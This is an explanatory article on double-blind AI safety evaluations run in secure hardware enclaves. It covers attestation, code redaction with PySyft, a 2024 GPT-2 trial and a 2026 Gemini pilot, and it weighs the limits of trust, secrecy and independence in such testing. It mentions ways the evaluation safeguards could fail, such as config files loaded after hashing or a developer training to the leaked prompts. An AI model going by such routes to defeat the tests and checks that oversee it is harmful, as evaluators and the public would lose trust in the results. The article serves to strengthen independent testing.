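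Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the H100 in 2024. They used public material in place of real secrets, with GPT-2 replacing an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset replacing the Institute's test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the code.

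### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave has to keep data hidden from whoever operates the machine. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

This would be little help if the program inside the enclave sent the test questions to someone. The tester therefore also needs to know which program is running, and finds out through a process called attestation:

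1. As each layer of software loads, from the start-up code to the program that runs the test, the machine computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
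3. The tester supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The tester compares the hashes with those of the software that both sides agreed to use, and sends the questions only if they all match.

If someone adds one line to the program to copy every question to an outside server, the program's hash changes, the comparison fails, and the tester sends nothing.

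A matching hash is useful only if the tester knows what the original software does. The best way to ensure this is to publish its source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. A tester who lacks the skill or time can ask somebody else to do this. The lowest layers of software come from the chip maker and remain closed, so the tester has to trust that company.

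Another difficulty is that the code that runs a language model may contain trade secrets. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a company black out parts of its code before the tester reviews it. An accompanying tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the tester doesn't need to read the hidden parts to know that they can't leak the questions. Testers can black out parts of their own code in the same way.

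### The Gemini pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind in which both sides had real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models.

One was AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a non-profit. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They were meant to get the model to help with weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, among other things. The other tester, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own unpublished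 prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

The testers judged whether each reply was harmful, so neither test needed reference answers like FrontierMath's, and the prompts were the most important part to keep secret. A developer who knew the prompts could train a model to refuse those particular requests.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The two sides agree to run a test. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the tester prepares the prompts and any code for analysing the replies.
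2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special access. The pilot used a machine on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or a mock test for the other to practise on. They can skip this if the model uses a standard interface.
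5. Each side sends its real material and code into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, including the check on any blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on. It then shuts down.

In AVERI's test, the prompts and replies stayed encrypted outside the enclave until AVERI decrypted them. AVERI's staff judged the replies. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and that the testers never saw the model's weights.

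Trask and colleagues published no safety scores from either test, and did not say how many prompts the testers used or what the tests cost. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can carry out the procedure, but not how safe the model is. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, but this is Nvidia's 2023 figure for the H100, not a measurement from the pilot. As in 2024, the main burden was the work people had to do, which now included legal agreements as well as code review.

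### What the testers still had to trust

The usual argument for trusting an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to break it. This argument is reasonable when the cloud company has nothing to gain from seeing the questions. In the pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation reports. AVERI and the Singapore institute therefore depended on Google to confirm that Google could not see their prompts.

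Intel made the processor and Nvidia made the GPU, so Google could not simply have forged a chip's signature. Someone other than Google could also check the reports in future. NCC Group's *Public Report*, a security assessment Google commissioned in 2025, describes Google's enclave service as already connected to an independent checking service from Intel.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact files because the build process uses private signing keys. More seriously, the code that ran Gemini included closed Google components that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. The testers couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, and the tool couldn't check all of it against the approved list. That check was supposed to guarantee that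 hidden code couldn't leak the prompts. AVERI knew about the problem and accepted it.

So Isaac and colleagues claim more than the pilot's safeguards justify when they say that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot still protected prompts much better than an ordinary interface, where a prompt can end up in training data because somebody forgot to exclude a log. In the pilot, a leak would probably have required someone to plant code deliberately or exploit a fault in the system. Accidental leakage is arguably the more common danger, and the enclave made it very unlikely.

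Systems of this kind do have faults. The security company Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that Meta had built to run AI features on private WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after computing the hashes. A dishonest Meta employee could have used such a file to load malicious code, and the hashes would still have matched. As in the Gemini pilot, the company running the machines was also the one that users needed protection from.

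The pilot was also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google and OpenMined call it "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its scale, since the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and Yesilyurt's group warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between enclaves could reveal information about a model's design.

The name "double-blind" is also disputable. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the real treatment, so their expectations can't affect the result. AVERI's staff knew they were judging Gemini, and Google knew who was testing the model and the general subject of the prompts, so each side was blind only to the other's property. A test that was blind in the medical sense would mix replies from several models and hide which model wrote each one, to remove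 any bias the judges had for or against Google. The pilot's procedure would allow this, but Trask and colleagues do not report that anyone did it.

### Secrecy, validity and independence

Keeping a test private does not make it a good test. FrontierMath's questions were mostly private for a year and a half, and during that time more than a third of them contained errors. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate "does not mean that your model is safe". Experts wrote AILuminate's prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so they differ from what real users type. A different selection of prompts could also give a noticeably different result.

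Secrecy also makes such weaknesses harder to find, as it does with SWE-bench Pro's commercial split. If AVERI misjudged a harmless reply, Google could not point out the error, though an independent reviewer could check a sample of prompts and verdicts in confidence.

Enclaves also could not have prevented the FrontierMath dispute, which was about ownership. OpenAI had paid for the problems and already had them, so hiding them from its servers during a test would have made little difference. New benchmarks of this kind are expensive, and one commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Most organisations with that much money to spend on testing AI have a stake in the results.

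The Gemini pilot was not fully independent of Google either. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. But MLCommons and the Singapore institute owned the prompts, and AVERI judged the replies to its own test, so Google had less control over the test than OpenAI had over FrontierMath.

A company can also pay for testing without owning the test. When xAI paid Epoch to run its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any result. Epoch published Grok 4's score of 2% on the Tier 4 problems.
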